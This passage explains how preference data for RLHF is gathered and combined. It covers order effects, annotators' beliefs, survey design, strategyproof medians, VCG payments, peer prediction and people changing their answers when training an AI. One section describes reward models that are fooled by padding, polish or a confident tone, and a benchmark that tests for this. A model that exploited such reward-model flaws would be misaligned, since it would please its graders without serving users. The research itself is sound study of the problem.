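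The formula also makes it hard to discount an answer only slightly. On CogBias the researchers used a k of 30 and a θ of 0.4, so a D of 0.5 reduces β to 0.05. In practice, the method almost ignores every answer that the detector rates as more likely biased than not. If all the answers to a question are biased, little information remains, whereas a respondent model with a term for the bias, like the bonus for Ana's first-listed option, could still learn from them.

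### Retraining on rewritten replies

A developer can also correct the reward model after training it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains an AI model to explain why a reward model scored one reply above another, then checks each explanation by editing the replies. If the explanation is that confident wording raises the score, then making the lower-scoring reply more confident should raise its score, and making the higher-scoring one less confident should lower it.

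From 50 pairs of replies, the researchers identified six features that one reward model favoured but that seemed unrelated to quality: padding, polished language, repetition of the user's details, loosely related material, a decisive tone, and precise ranges of uncertainty.

To remove these habits, the researchers start with a pair of replies that a person has compared. They leave the preferred reply alone and rewrite the rejected one to include one of the habits, such as padding the reply by repeating a point. An AI model checks that the preferred reply is still better in substance. The researchers then train the reward model to score the preferred reply higher, so it learns that padding doesn't make up for worse content.

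They compared this with training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The scores below are for RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial features or tricks can fool a reward model:

| Reward model | Before | After ordinary extra data | After rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The rewritten pairs gave the best results for all three models, but ordinary data alone produced more than half of each improvement. On a second test of bias, the rewritten pairs accounted for more of the improvement in the first two models. FsfairX's score rose from 62.6 to 65.1 with ordinary data and to 70.4 with the rewritten pairs. General ability rose slightly for FsfairX and fell slightly for the other two.

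Training on these pairs could overcorrect. The added feature always appears in the losing reply, so a reward model could learn to penalise it instead of ignoring it. That would be harmful for a feature like a range of uncertainty, which is useful when accurate.

AI models also largely determined which biases to remove, since GPT-5.5 grouped and filtered the candidates. Some of the six habits could reflect things people value. Repeating a user's details may be padding, or it may reassure an anxious person that the chatbot has understood. The new training pairs rely on the assumption that annotators would still prefer the same reply after the other one had changed, but the researchers didn't ask them. A developer could check by showing some of the rewritten pairs to the original annotators.

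## Changing how the question is asked

A designer who suspects that a question affects people's answers can change the question instead of correcting the answers afterwards. Ana's assistant, for example, suspects that she favours whatever comes first on a list. It has always put the saving on rent first, so it can easily change the order.

### Swapping the order

With rent first, Ana took €100 over 10 minutes 62% of the time. The log-odds that she takes the money are therefore r + b − c = 0.5, where r is the value of €100 to her, c is the value of 10 minutes, and b is the bonus for coming first. If the assistant puts the commute first, the commute gets the bonus instead, and the log-odds become r − c − b. The log-odds in the two orders differ by 2b, and their average is r − c, which doesn't include the bonus.

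Together with her even split between €200 and 30 minutes, the new result determines all three unknowns:

| How often she takes the money when the commute comes first | Bonus b | r | c | Weights for rent and commuting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 60 and 40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 57 and 43 |
| 38% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 and 50 |

If Ana answered once and took the money, that would favour no bonus over a bonus of 0.5 by only 62 to 38. With 100 answers, the typical error is 5 points, well below the 24-point gap between the top and bottom rows. Nobody will answer one question 100 times, so the assistant would vary the order across many pairs of flats and fit one bonus to all of them. This works if the bonus is about the same in every pair and a flat's place on the list is worth nothing to her in itself.

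The assistant should also record which order it used. Suppose the bonus is 2 and one flat leads another by 1. Ana will pick the better flat 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, or 61% overall. Someone who saw only the 61% would estimate a lead of 0.45. Random ordering turns the bias into noise, which leaves the better flat ahead but makes its lead look smaller. With the order recorded, the assistant can estimate the bonus and recover the full lead.

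Swapping the order of two flats is a clean test because the flats themselves stay the same. There is no equally clean test for whether annotators favour long replies, because shortening a reply usually changes what it says.

### Teaching people how to compare

A more ambitious approach is to change how people make comparisons, so that their answers fit the respondent model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested this with the delivery task that Knox and colleagues had used, in which people compare short clips of a van's driving. The researchers tried to move some people towards judging clips by summed reward and others towards judging them by regret, or how far the driving fell short of the best possible. They did this in three ways:

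- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's summed reward or regret, but nobody told participants to use it.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on other maps with feedback. They then compared 50 pairs of clips without seeing the numbers.
- **Rewording.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage summed reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage regret.

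The table gives the share of answers that matched each model, first in a control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence:

| Change | People per group | Matched summed reward | Matched regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
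| Rewording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the numbers worked well for both models, but a designer must already know what people value to calculate them. Training and rewording don't require this knowledge.

People trained on the van then compared the paths of a spaceship in a new task with different point values. Training in summed reward carried over, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, because calculating regret means working out the best possible future from each position. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate (2.4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, against 1.2) and rated their skill at the calculation lower (4.6 against 6.0). There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people's choices already matched regret 72.9% of the time.

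Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a follow-up with ten people per group, the map had tunnels that sent the van to a random place. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge paths by where the van ended up, including by luck. Answers did not move significantly towards this standard, but they did move significantly towards regret, which is based on the decision to enter a tunnel, regardless of luck.

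The researchers then fitted reward functions to the answers and checked how often these functions led to near-optimal driving. In most cases, functions fitted to the influenced group's answers did so more often than those fitted to the control group's. This was true even for people who were trained in regret and then judged the spaceship, although their answers matched the regret model no better than the control group's did.

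The clearest exception was training people in summed reward on the original task. Their answers fitted the assumed model much better but led to good driving less often. The researchers attribute this to an ambiguity in summed reward, which can leave the van with no incentive to reach its destination. Getting people to follow a model does not help if the model leaves out what the designer needs to know.

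These results come from few people. The statistical tests compared individual answers, but one person's 50 answers are likely to resemble each other. If the correlation between them were 0.1, the 500 answers from each trained group would contain about as much information as 85 independent ones. The 22-point gain from training in summed reward would still be unlikely to be due to chance, but the 10-point gain from rewording could easily be.

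The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first rewording experiment for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention. In the training experiment, they excluded nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

### Better answers or expected answers

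The interventions changed how participants turned the point values they had learned into answers. They were not meant to change the values themselves, which were the same for everyone. Training participants can keep an algorithm from inferring the wrong values from their answers, just as agreeing on a unit of measurement prevents misunderstandings.

Whether training also removes a bias depends on how people would have answered without it. People trained in regret said they agreed with the rule most of the time (an average of 6.3 out of 7), and untrained people already followed it in most of their answers. Training probably helped them do more reliably what they were already trying to do. People trained in summed reward gave an average of only 4.2, so many of them were applying a rule they often disagreed with. An algorithm that assumes the same rule can still learn their values from their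 answers, but a designer would be wrong to read each answer as what the person preferred.

The researchers also asked the trained groups which path had the "highest score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", but asked the control group which path they preferred. Some of the effect may therefore come from asking about arithmetic instead of preference.

In the experiment, participants did this arithmetic with the values they had learned, but instructions to real annotators could supply values they don't hold. Suppose Ana's assistant asks, "Which flat is cheaper if you count each minute of commuting as €7 a month?" Her answers will be almost perfectly consistent and will imply weights close to 60 and 40 whatever she cares about, because those weights come from the assistant's question.

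Detailed instructions have caused this kind of problem before. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how UCLA researchers classified television programmes by level of violence. The researchers concentrated on getting their coders to agree with one another, and succeeded. But the result put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime, and few viewers would have agreed with that.

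Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds and small pilot studies to check whether people disagree because the instructions are unclear or because their own judgements differ. Clearer rules help in the first case. For concepts such as sexist or political language, they advise designers to rely on people's existing understanding of the term and to expect some disagreement. High agreement is therefore good evidence that the instructions are clear, but weak evidence that designers are asking about the right thing.

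*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests collecting separate answers for each preference model, so designers may not have to choose a single way of comparing. For example, people will say that winning a lottery is better than losing it when asked about outcomes, but they may say that buying the ticket was a mistake when asked about decisions. A system trained only on the answers about outcomes might buy tickets, while one trained only on the answers about decisions might not learn that winning is good.

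### What annotators believe about the system

People may also change their answers because they know a system will learn from them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites work by Lauren Treiman and colleagues, who found that people sometimes override their own judgement to teach a system the norms they want it to have. An annotator who does this has to guess how their answers will affect the system.

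*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car choosing between a short route along the edge of a cliff and a longer, safe one. An annotator who expects the car to drive perfectly should prefer the short route. But if the trained car will make mistakes, that preference could lead it to drive off the cliff.

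Suppose the risky route is worth 10 if the car gets through and −10 if it doesn't, and the safe route is worth 0. If the car fails 70% of the time, the risky route is worth −4 on average. An annotator who knows this will prefer the safe route, while one who thinks the car never fails will prefer the risky one, even though both assign the same value to each outcome. A designer who assumes they have the same beliefs will wrongly conclude that they have different values.

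Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal beliefs as those that would lead annotators to give the answers that produce the best trained system. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions,

loss from mistaken beliefs ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

where δ is the largest gap between the value an annotator assigns to an action and its value under the ideal beliefs, and γ is how much of a reward's value remains after one step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a gap of 2 could cost up to 20, because the system may repeat the resulting mistake many times. The proof assumes that annotators compare single actions without random slips, and that the system obeys every preference.

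The researchers also trained a simulated agent to reach a goal near two cliffs. The agent made random moves at a fixed rate, and simulated annotators answered as if the rate were 0%, 10%, 30% or 50%. The table shows the agent's average score:

| Rate the annotators assumed | True rate 0% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
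| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

Accurate beliefs gave the best score in three of the four columns. But when the agent made random moves 10% of the time, annotators who thought it made none did twice as well as those who knew the truth. Beliefs closer to the truth weren't always better either. When the true rate was 30%, annotators who assumed 10% did worse than those who assumed 0%. So accurate beliefs are a sensible aim, but they don't guarantee the best result.

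Dandekar and colleagues tested whether beliefs affect real people's answers. They recruited 259 participants and analysed data from 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched a self-driving car obey the law and overtake safely. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

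People who had seen the crashes gave more cautious answers than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). About two times in three, a randomly chosen person from the first group would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person from the second. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so it is unclear which video had the effect.

The researchers used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. To check participants' beliefs, they had GPT-4 rate the participants' written descriptions of the car. Participants who had seen the crashes described it less favourably. This supports the idea that beliefs affected the answers, but a crash video could also make people more cautious about driving in general.

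Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits, such as a vehicle's unusually wide turning circle. Developers who collect answers in several rounds could also show annotators how the latest version behaves. The researchers didn't train a car on people's answers, so they didn't test whether following this advice improves driving.

The advice makes sense for false beliefs in general. Ana's assistant could print the travel time on the listing instead of modelling her mistake about how long the commute would take. But telling people more isn't always right. When someone could gain by slanting their answer, a designer may want to hide from that person what they stand to gain.

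### Asking again

Designers can also include some questions only to check the answers to others. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items in a later session, rewording some, and presenting others in a different order. An answer that keeps changing when the same question is repeated suggests a non-attitude, and one that changes only with the wording suggests a constructed preference.

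A designer needs to repeat some questions word for word and others with new wording to separate the effect of the wording from annotators' ordinary inconsistency. Suppose annotators pick the same reply 80% of the time when they see the same question twice, and 70% when the second version is reworded. Only the 10-point difference is an effect of the wording, because annotators contradict themselves 20% of the time even when the wording stays the same. If the new wording also raises support for one reply from 50% to 60%, it has introduced a bias as well as noise.

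The interval between repeats matters too. People asked again after five minutes may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, while those asked again after a year may have changed their minds.

Repeating every comparison would double the cost, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating a small subset would still be useful. If a developer collects 10,000 comparisons and repeats 500 of them, the typical error in the agreement rate is about 2 percentage points. That is accurate enough to compare two versions of the instructions, but not to judge each annotator.

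Developers probably cannot avoid this work by choosing more consistent annotators in advance. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference in consistency between people. Inconsistencies also remained among people who passed attention checks. In a small separate survey, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording.

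Repeating a question cannot show that two people understand it differently. To detect this, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing people about how they interpret the question, or using a statistical test called differential item functioning. The test checks whether people who answer most questions about helpfulness alike still differ by group on one of them. If they do, that question may mean something different to each group.

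### Letting people decline, and giving them time

When a form requires an answer, someone without a view has to invent one. Ghafouri and colleagues report that adding an "I don't know" option to surveys greatly changes the distribution of answers. In the earlier example of 100 annotators, the 40 who had no view could then leave the result to the 60 who did.

But people who have a view may also decline because they are tired or find the comparison hard. Suppose 48 of the 60 prefer reply A and 12 prefer B, but half of B's supporters are unsure and decline. The count becomes 48 to 6, and A's fitted lead rises from 1.39 to 2.08. A designer should check who declines and on which questions.

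It also helps to offer "equally good" and "no opinion" as separate options, because a respondent model can use the first as information about a person's preferences, while the second gives little information about the options. The delivery task had a single "can't tell" button, and the researchers discarded those answers. Training made people use the button less. The control group chose it for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with nine for people trained in regret and three for people trained in summed reward. Training may have made the comparisons clearer, or it may have given people a rule to apply when they had no preference.

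There is less evidence about giving people more time. Ghafouri and colleagues say time pressure encourages snap judgements, but they didn't test this. Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks, or long ones split into small pieces, because tired people make more mistakes.

More thought may not always help. The people who calculated regret step by step found it tiring, while untrained people followed the same standard fairly well without calculating anything. The researchers suggest that training people to judge regret quickly and intuitively might work better. Designers could test whether waiting helps by making a random half of annotators wait before answering, then asking everyone the same questions again a few days later. If the people who waited changed fewer answers, waiting reduced noise, although it might not have reduced bias.

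### Annotation as a survey

Survey designers are familiar with order effects, leading questions and missing "don't know" options. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is partly survey research, since developers choose respondents, ask them questions and combine the answers. They find that current practice falls short of survey research standards in several ways, including how developers define the population they are asking about and whether their questions measure what they intend.

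Survey researchers distinguish between measurement errors, which concern whether the answers are correct, and representation errors, which concern who responds (Eckman, 2025). Better wording can improve measurement, but if a developer wants to know what the public values and asks only people who do paid tasks online, no wording will add the missing views.

D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that RLHF is also a form of content moderation, because it determines what a chatbot may say. Developers tell annotators in advance what good behaviour means, then filter out or merge their disagreements. In an ordinary survey, such instructions would count as leading the respondent, but a company that moderates content needs its moderators to apply the same rules.

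The standard that applies depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne (2026) distinguishes three. Annotators may apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers could review, and then it is reasonable to train them until they agree with the designers. They may instead provide independent evidence about some fact, in which case instructions should make them more accurate without suggesting the answer. Or they may represent the public, with authority to decide how the system behaves, and training them to give the designers' answers would defeat the purpose of asking them.

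Outsiders often can't tell which role a developer had in mind. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards, and conclude that developers disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to judge whose values a chatbot reflects. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which draws on the company's documents for its o3 and o4-mini models, gives OpenAI zeros for disclosing where its new human-generated data came from, what instructions it gave the people who produced the data, and how it paid and protected them.

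A zero means the company didn't publish the information, so its instructions may have been excellent. But without seeing them, someone who notices that a chatbot gives cautious answers cannot know whether annotators preferred caution or were told to choose it.

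## Self-serving reports and incentives for honest answers

Clearer questions and better models of respondents help when people are trying to answer accurately. They do little to correct for deliberate exaggeration, as when the flatmate overstated how much rent should count because she knew the assistant would average her answer with someone else's.

Self-interest can bias people's answers even when they aren't trying to sway the result. Someone may say that a building's carbon emissions matter a lot to him because he wants to sound responsible, even if his answer changes nothing. A flatmate who works on the edge of town may sincerely come to believe that any fair household would put more weight on commuting. A designer can discourage exaggeration meant to sway the result by changing how the answers are combined, but that won't help with someone who wants to look good or someone who believes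 what she says.

### Averages and medians

Suppose three flatmates think the weight on rent should be 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If they answer honestly and the assistant takes the average, the weight is 0.5. If the first flatmate reports 0.9 instead, the average rises to 0.6, which is what she wants. But if the assistant takes the median, or middle answer, her 0.9 has no effect, because 0.5 is still in the middle. She could move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which would take it further from the 0.6 she wants.

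The same is true of the other two flatmates, as long as each prefers a weight closer to their own. Economists call a procedure strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

Under the averaging rule, all three have reason to respond to each other's exaggerations, and they end up reporting 1, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5 again, so the household is no worse off. But the assistant now has a badly wrong idea of what two of the flatmates value, which will matter if it later has to choose for one of them alone.

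The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far away the extreme answers are, but this is also its weakness when those answers are honest. If the third flatmate honestly wanted a weight of 0 instead of 0.4, the average would fall to 0.37 but the median would stay at 0.5.

### What one annotator can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who care how the finished system behaves. Each annotator has a weight for every feature of a reply, and the developer wants the system with the highest average value across annotators. An annotator can answer comparisons as if they had different weights.

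In a version of their simplest example, one annotator cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on both features, while reply B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75, and the first annotator gets 0.5. If he answers as though he disliked warmth as much as he likes detail, A appears to be worth nothing to him, so its total falls to 0.5. B then wins, and he gets 0.75.

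The researchers also prove that a single strategic annotator can ruin the result of one published method, which fits weights for each annotator and maximises the total. Suppose ten annotators give accuracy a weight of 1, an eleventh gives warmth a weight of 1, and nobody cares about emoji:

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Emoji | True total value | Total if the eleventh annotator claims a weight of 10 on emoji |
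|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 9 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Reply B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 |

The eleventh annotator gets the reply with a little warmth by pretending to love emoji, and the group's total value falls from 90 to 1. The loss can't exceed the best reply's value, but in the worst case it is nearly that large.

The example works only if one person can claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. A developer could block this version of the attack by rescaling each annotator's weights to the same total, but that would also erase honest differences in how strongly people feel.

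Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, so no user can claim an enormous weight, but users can still gain by misreporting. In the earlier example with 100 users and three replies, reply B won 65% of its comparisons and ranked above reply A, which won 60% and was the favourite of 60 users. If 11 of those 60 users falsely say they prefer C to B, B's win rate falls to 59.5% and A ranks first. The misreporting arguably improves the outcome here, since A also had the highest average value.

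### The price of a strategyproof rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best system available. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. Under this theorem, if there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, a strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance must either always follow the same voter or only ever choose from the same two options.

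Following a single annotator can lose almost all of the available value. Suppose the first of 100 annotators values reply A at 1 and reply B at 0.99, while the other 99 value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. A rule that follows the first annotator picks A, which has a total value of about 1, even though B's total is nearly 100.

Choosing the annotator by lottery is also strategyproof, and in this example it would pick B 99% of the time. The researchers therefore give a harder case, in which each annotator has a different favourite worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. Whoever wins the lottery picks their own favourite, which has a total value of about 1, so the shared second choice, worth nearly 100 in total, is almost never chosen.

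These are worst cases, and following one annotator does little harm if annotators mostly agree. The theorem also assumes that people could have any preferences at all. The median works for the three flatmates because their preferences are simpler, since each likes a weight less the further it is from their own favorite.

### A median for many features

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to systems with many features. Their method, the pessimistic median, has three steps:

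1. For each annotator, fit weights to their comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, and find the range of weights that could plausibly have produced those answers.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators. Repeat this for every combination of plausible weights.
3. Value each possible system by the least favourable of these sets of medians, and choose the system that does best.

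If the developer could see the reported weights directly, honesty would always be an annotator's best strategy. Because the weights have to be estimated from a limited number of comparisons, an annotator may still gain a little by misreporting. Leaving out some terms that grow slowly, the bounds are

gain from misreporting ≤ constant × κ × √(d / n)

loss compared with the best system ≤ constant × √(d / k) + constant × κ* × k × √(d / n)

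where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons from each annotator, and k is the number of annotators. The factor κ is larger when an annotator's comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the system could behave, and κ* measures the same thing for the best system only.

Collecting four times as many comparisons from each annotator halves the limit on what each can gain by misreporting. Adding annotators reduces the first part of the loss but increases the second. To keep the second part from growing, a developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

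These guarantees assume that the developer can set each feature independently. Each feature then becomes a separate vote on whether the system should have more or less of it, and nobody gains by voting against their own preference. Flats do not work this way, because the cheap ones tend to be far from the centre. Suppose three flatmates must choose between the distant flat, which saves €120, and the near one, which saves 20 minutes:

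| | Value of €100 | Value of 10 minutes | Distant flat | Near flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flatmate | 2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Second flatmate | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Third flatmate | 3 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Median of the values | 2 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Using the medians, the assistant picks the distant flat, but the first flatmate prefers the near one. If she claims that money is worth nothing to her, the median value of €100 falls to 1. The near flat then wins by 2.2 to 1.2, so the rule is no longer strategyproof.

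The bound on the loss also relies on the median weight getting close to the average weight as more annotators join. This happens when people's weights are spread symmetrically around the average, but not when they are skewed. In the earlier example about college advice, information about the Pell Grant had an average value of 3.2 but a median of −1, and asking more people would not close that gap. A method based on the median would leave the information out, even if everyone answered honestly.

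### Charging for influence

A developer can also keep the same rule and make exaggeration expensive. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one chatbot for several paying groups, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialisms. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company trains the chatbot to maximise the groups' total value, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

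They show that without payments, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting. If a group sees some value in every reply but likes some more than others, it can gain by understating the value of its least favourite, whatever the other groups report.

To discourage this, Sun and colleagues extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, a standard tool from auction theory. Each group pays for the loss that its participation causes the others:

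payment = best result for the others without this group − result for the others with it

Suppose there are two groups of equal size and two possible replies, which the original chatbot gives equally often. The first group values the replies at 1 and 0.5, and the second at 0.5 and 1. With the penalty λ set to 1, the training formula from the earlier discussion of sycophancy gives these results for the first group:

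| What the first group reports | Chance of its preferred reply | Value to the group | Payment | Value after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 (honest) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 0 (exaggerated) | 62% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

The group would gain 0.06 by exaggerating without the payment, which makes honesty the better choice. Sun and colleagues prove that, with such payments, every group's best strategy is to report both its preferences and its size honestly. In experiments with language models, they found that groups could gain by misreporting and that the payments encouraged honesty.

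Such payments suit a service with paying customers, but it would be strange to charge annotators, who work for a wage. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are often impractical. The calculation also assumes that money matters equally to every group, but a rich hospital may pay for extra influence that a poor one can't afford.

### Paying people to report what they think

Most annotators will hardly notice how their answers affect a chatbot, so they have little reason to exaggerate, but they may also have little reason to think carefully or to admit an unpopular view. In such cases, a designer can reward the answer itself.

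The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, published in 1964, gives people an incentive to report honestly the most they would pay for something. Suppose an express bus pass is worth €67 a month to Ana because it would cut 10 minutes from her commute. She names the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random between €0 and €100. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the pass at the price drawn. Otherwise she doesn't get it.

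Her figure determines whether she buys the pass but not what she pays, so she does best by naming €67, which is what the pass is worth to her. If she says €81, she may have to buy it for more than that, at a price of up to €81. If she says €50, she may miss the chance to buy it at €60, which she would gladly have paid.

However, saying €81 loses her only about €1 on average, and being off by €5 loses her about 12 cents, so she has little financial reason to work out the exact figure. The designer also has to be able to sell the thing being valued, which rules out a protected wetland.

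Comparing two chatbot replies involves no sale, so a designer could instead pay annotators for agreeing with one another. Suppose careful annotators pick the better reply 80% of the time. Two careful annotators then agree 68% of the time, while someone who guesses agrees with a careful annotator 50% of the time. If annotators value the effort of careful reading at 5 cents per comparison, a payment of 28 cents per agreement would just cover it.

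Annotators who are rewarded for agreeing could agree 100% of the time by always picking the first reply. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed subtracting how often two people agree across different questions from how often they agree on the same question. Always picking the first reply then earns nothing, because the two rates are equal. Careful annotators still earn something because they agree 18 percentage points more often on the same question than across different ones.

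Peer prediction methods use other people's answers to reward honesty. Paying for simple agreement also gives people with unusual values a reason to hide them. In the earlier example, 80 annotators liked brief replies, 20 liked detailed ones, and each followed their own taste 90% of the time. When the two groups want different replies, a random colleague picks the brief one 74% of the time. Someone who likes detail can nearly triple their pay, on average, by choosing the brief reply.

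### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

answer score = ln(share who gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the predictions.

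The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose annotators have to choose between a blunt reply and a gentle one. Those who prefer the blunt reply expect 35% of people to choose it, and those who prefer the gentle reply expect 20%. If each person trusts their own prediction and knows how both groups tend to predict, they can work out the score they should expect:

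| True preference | Expected score for answering "blunt" | Expected score for answering "gentle" |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | +0.36 | −0.13 |
| Gentle | −0.11 | +0.04 |

For example, someone who prefers the blunt reply expects 35% of people to choose it and expects the average prediction to be 24.3%. The natural logarithm of 0.35/0.243 is about 0.36. Both kinds of annotator expect to do better by answering honestly, even though fewer people prefer the blunt reply.

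If 40% of people choose the blunt reply and the average prediction was 25%, those who chose it score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. Those who chose the gentle reply score −0.20. They lose points although they were honest, because the method gives honest answers the highest expected score but doesn't guarantee that each one will raise a person's score.

A second score rewards good predictions:

prediction score = sum over answers of actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share)

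A perfect prediction scores zero. Here, people who predicted 35% lose about 0.01, and those who predicted 20% lose 0.10. Prelec assumes in his proof that the number of respondents is very large and that people with the same opinion make the same predictions about others.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method in 2012 in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. Some respondents learned that a donation to charity would be larger if their answers scored as more truthful. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others, and 22.5% admitted to ending data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6%. Few people would confess to misconduct they hadn't committed, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth. This is some evidence that incentives can reduce self-flattering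 answers, at least when people believe the scoring works.

All these methods reward people for reporting what they believe, so they don't correct sincere mistakes. If Ana thinks the express bus saves 10 minutes when it saves only 3, naming €67 still seems like her best strategy, although the pass is worth only €20 to her. Strategyproof rules have the same limitation. Kleine Buening and colleagues define an honest annotator as one who answers according to their true weights, apart from random errors. A sincerely biased person does not fit that definition, and no incentive in the method would bring their answers closer to their true weights.

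### People who know they are training an AI

People may also change their answers to teach a system something, even when it costs them money. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

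In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. Participants were told that half of the offers came from an AI and half from other people. About half of the participants also learned that their responses would train an AI that they would face in a later session. This group rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than the control group did, but the groups did not differ significantly on fair offers.

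These participants might have wanted better offers for themselves later. In the second experiment, 127 people trained an AI they expected to meet again, 107 trained one that only other people would meet, and 101 were in the control group. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group and did not differ significantly from each other. The reported statistics imply an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second.

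Rejecting unfair offers cost participants little in these experiments. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an offer of $3 cost them 15 cents if that round came up, or less than a cent on average. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. Some of them may have felt watched and answered partly to look principled.

Later experiments make a selfish motive less likely. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their proposals. They would have earned the most by accepting unfair offers, because doing so paid them immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. Across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers conclude that people relied more on intuition than calculation.

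The effect can also outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When the researchers invited participants back to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before still behaved differently. A designer therefore can't assume that people will return to their usual answers as soon as the training stops.

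Mentioning AI training may not be enough to change what people do. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their responses train an AI, but most chose not to read about how it would use them. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. Some of this difference may come from who chose to read. Either way, a dataset can mix answers from people who were trying to teach the AI with answers from people who weren't, with nothing to tell them apart.

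Treiman and colleagues describe these shifts as a problem for systems that try to learn unbiased preferences. That is right if the designer wants to know which offers people would normally accept. But a person who turns down $2 so that an AI will treat others fairly may also be reporting a value about how an AI should behave. If the designer wants to know what offers an AI should make, the answers people give during training could be the better evidence.

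Asking people both what they would do and what norm they endorse would help to separate the two. A designer could ask "Would you accept this offer?" and then "Should an AI make offers like this?" Someone who can express the norm in the second answer has less reason to express it in the first.

### Choosing without knowing your position

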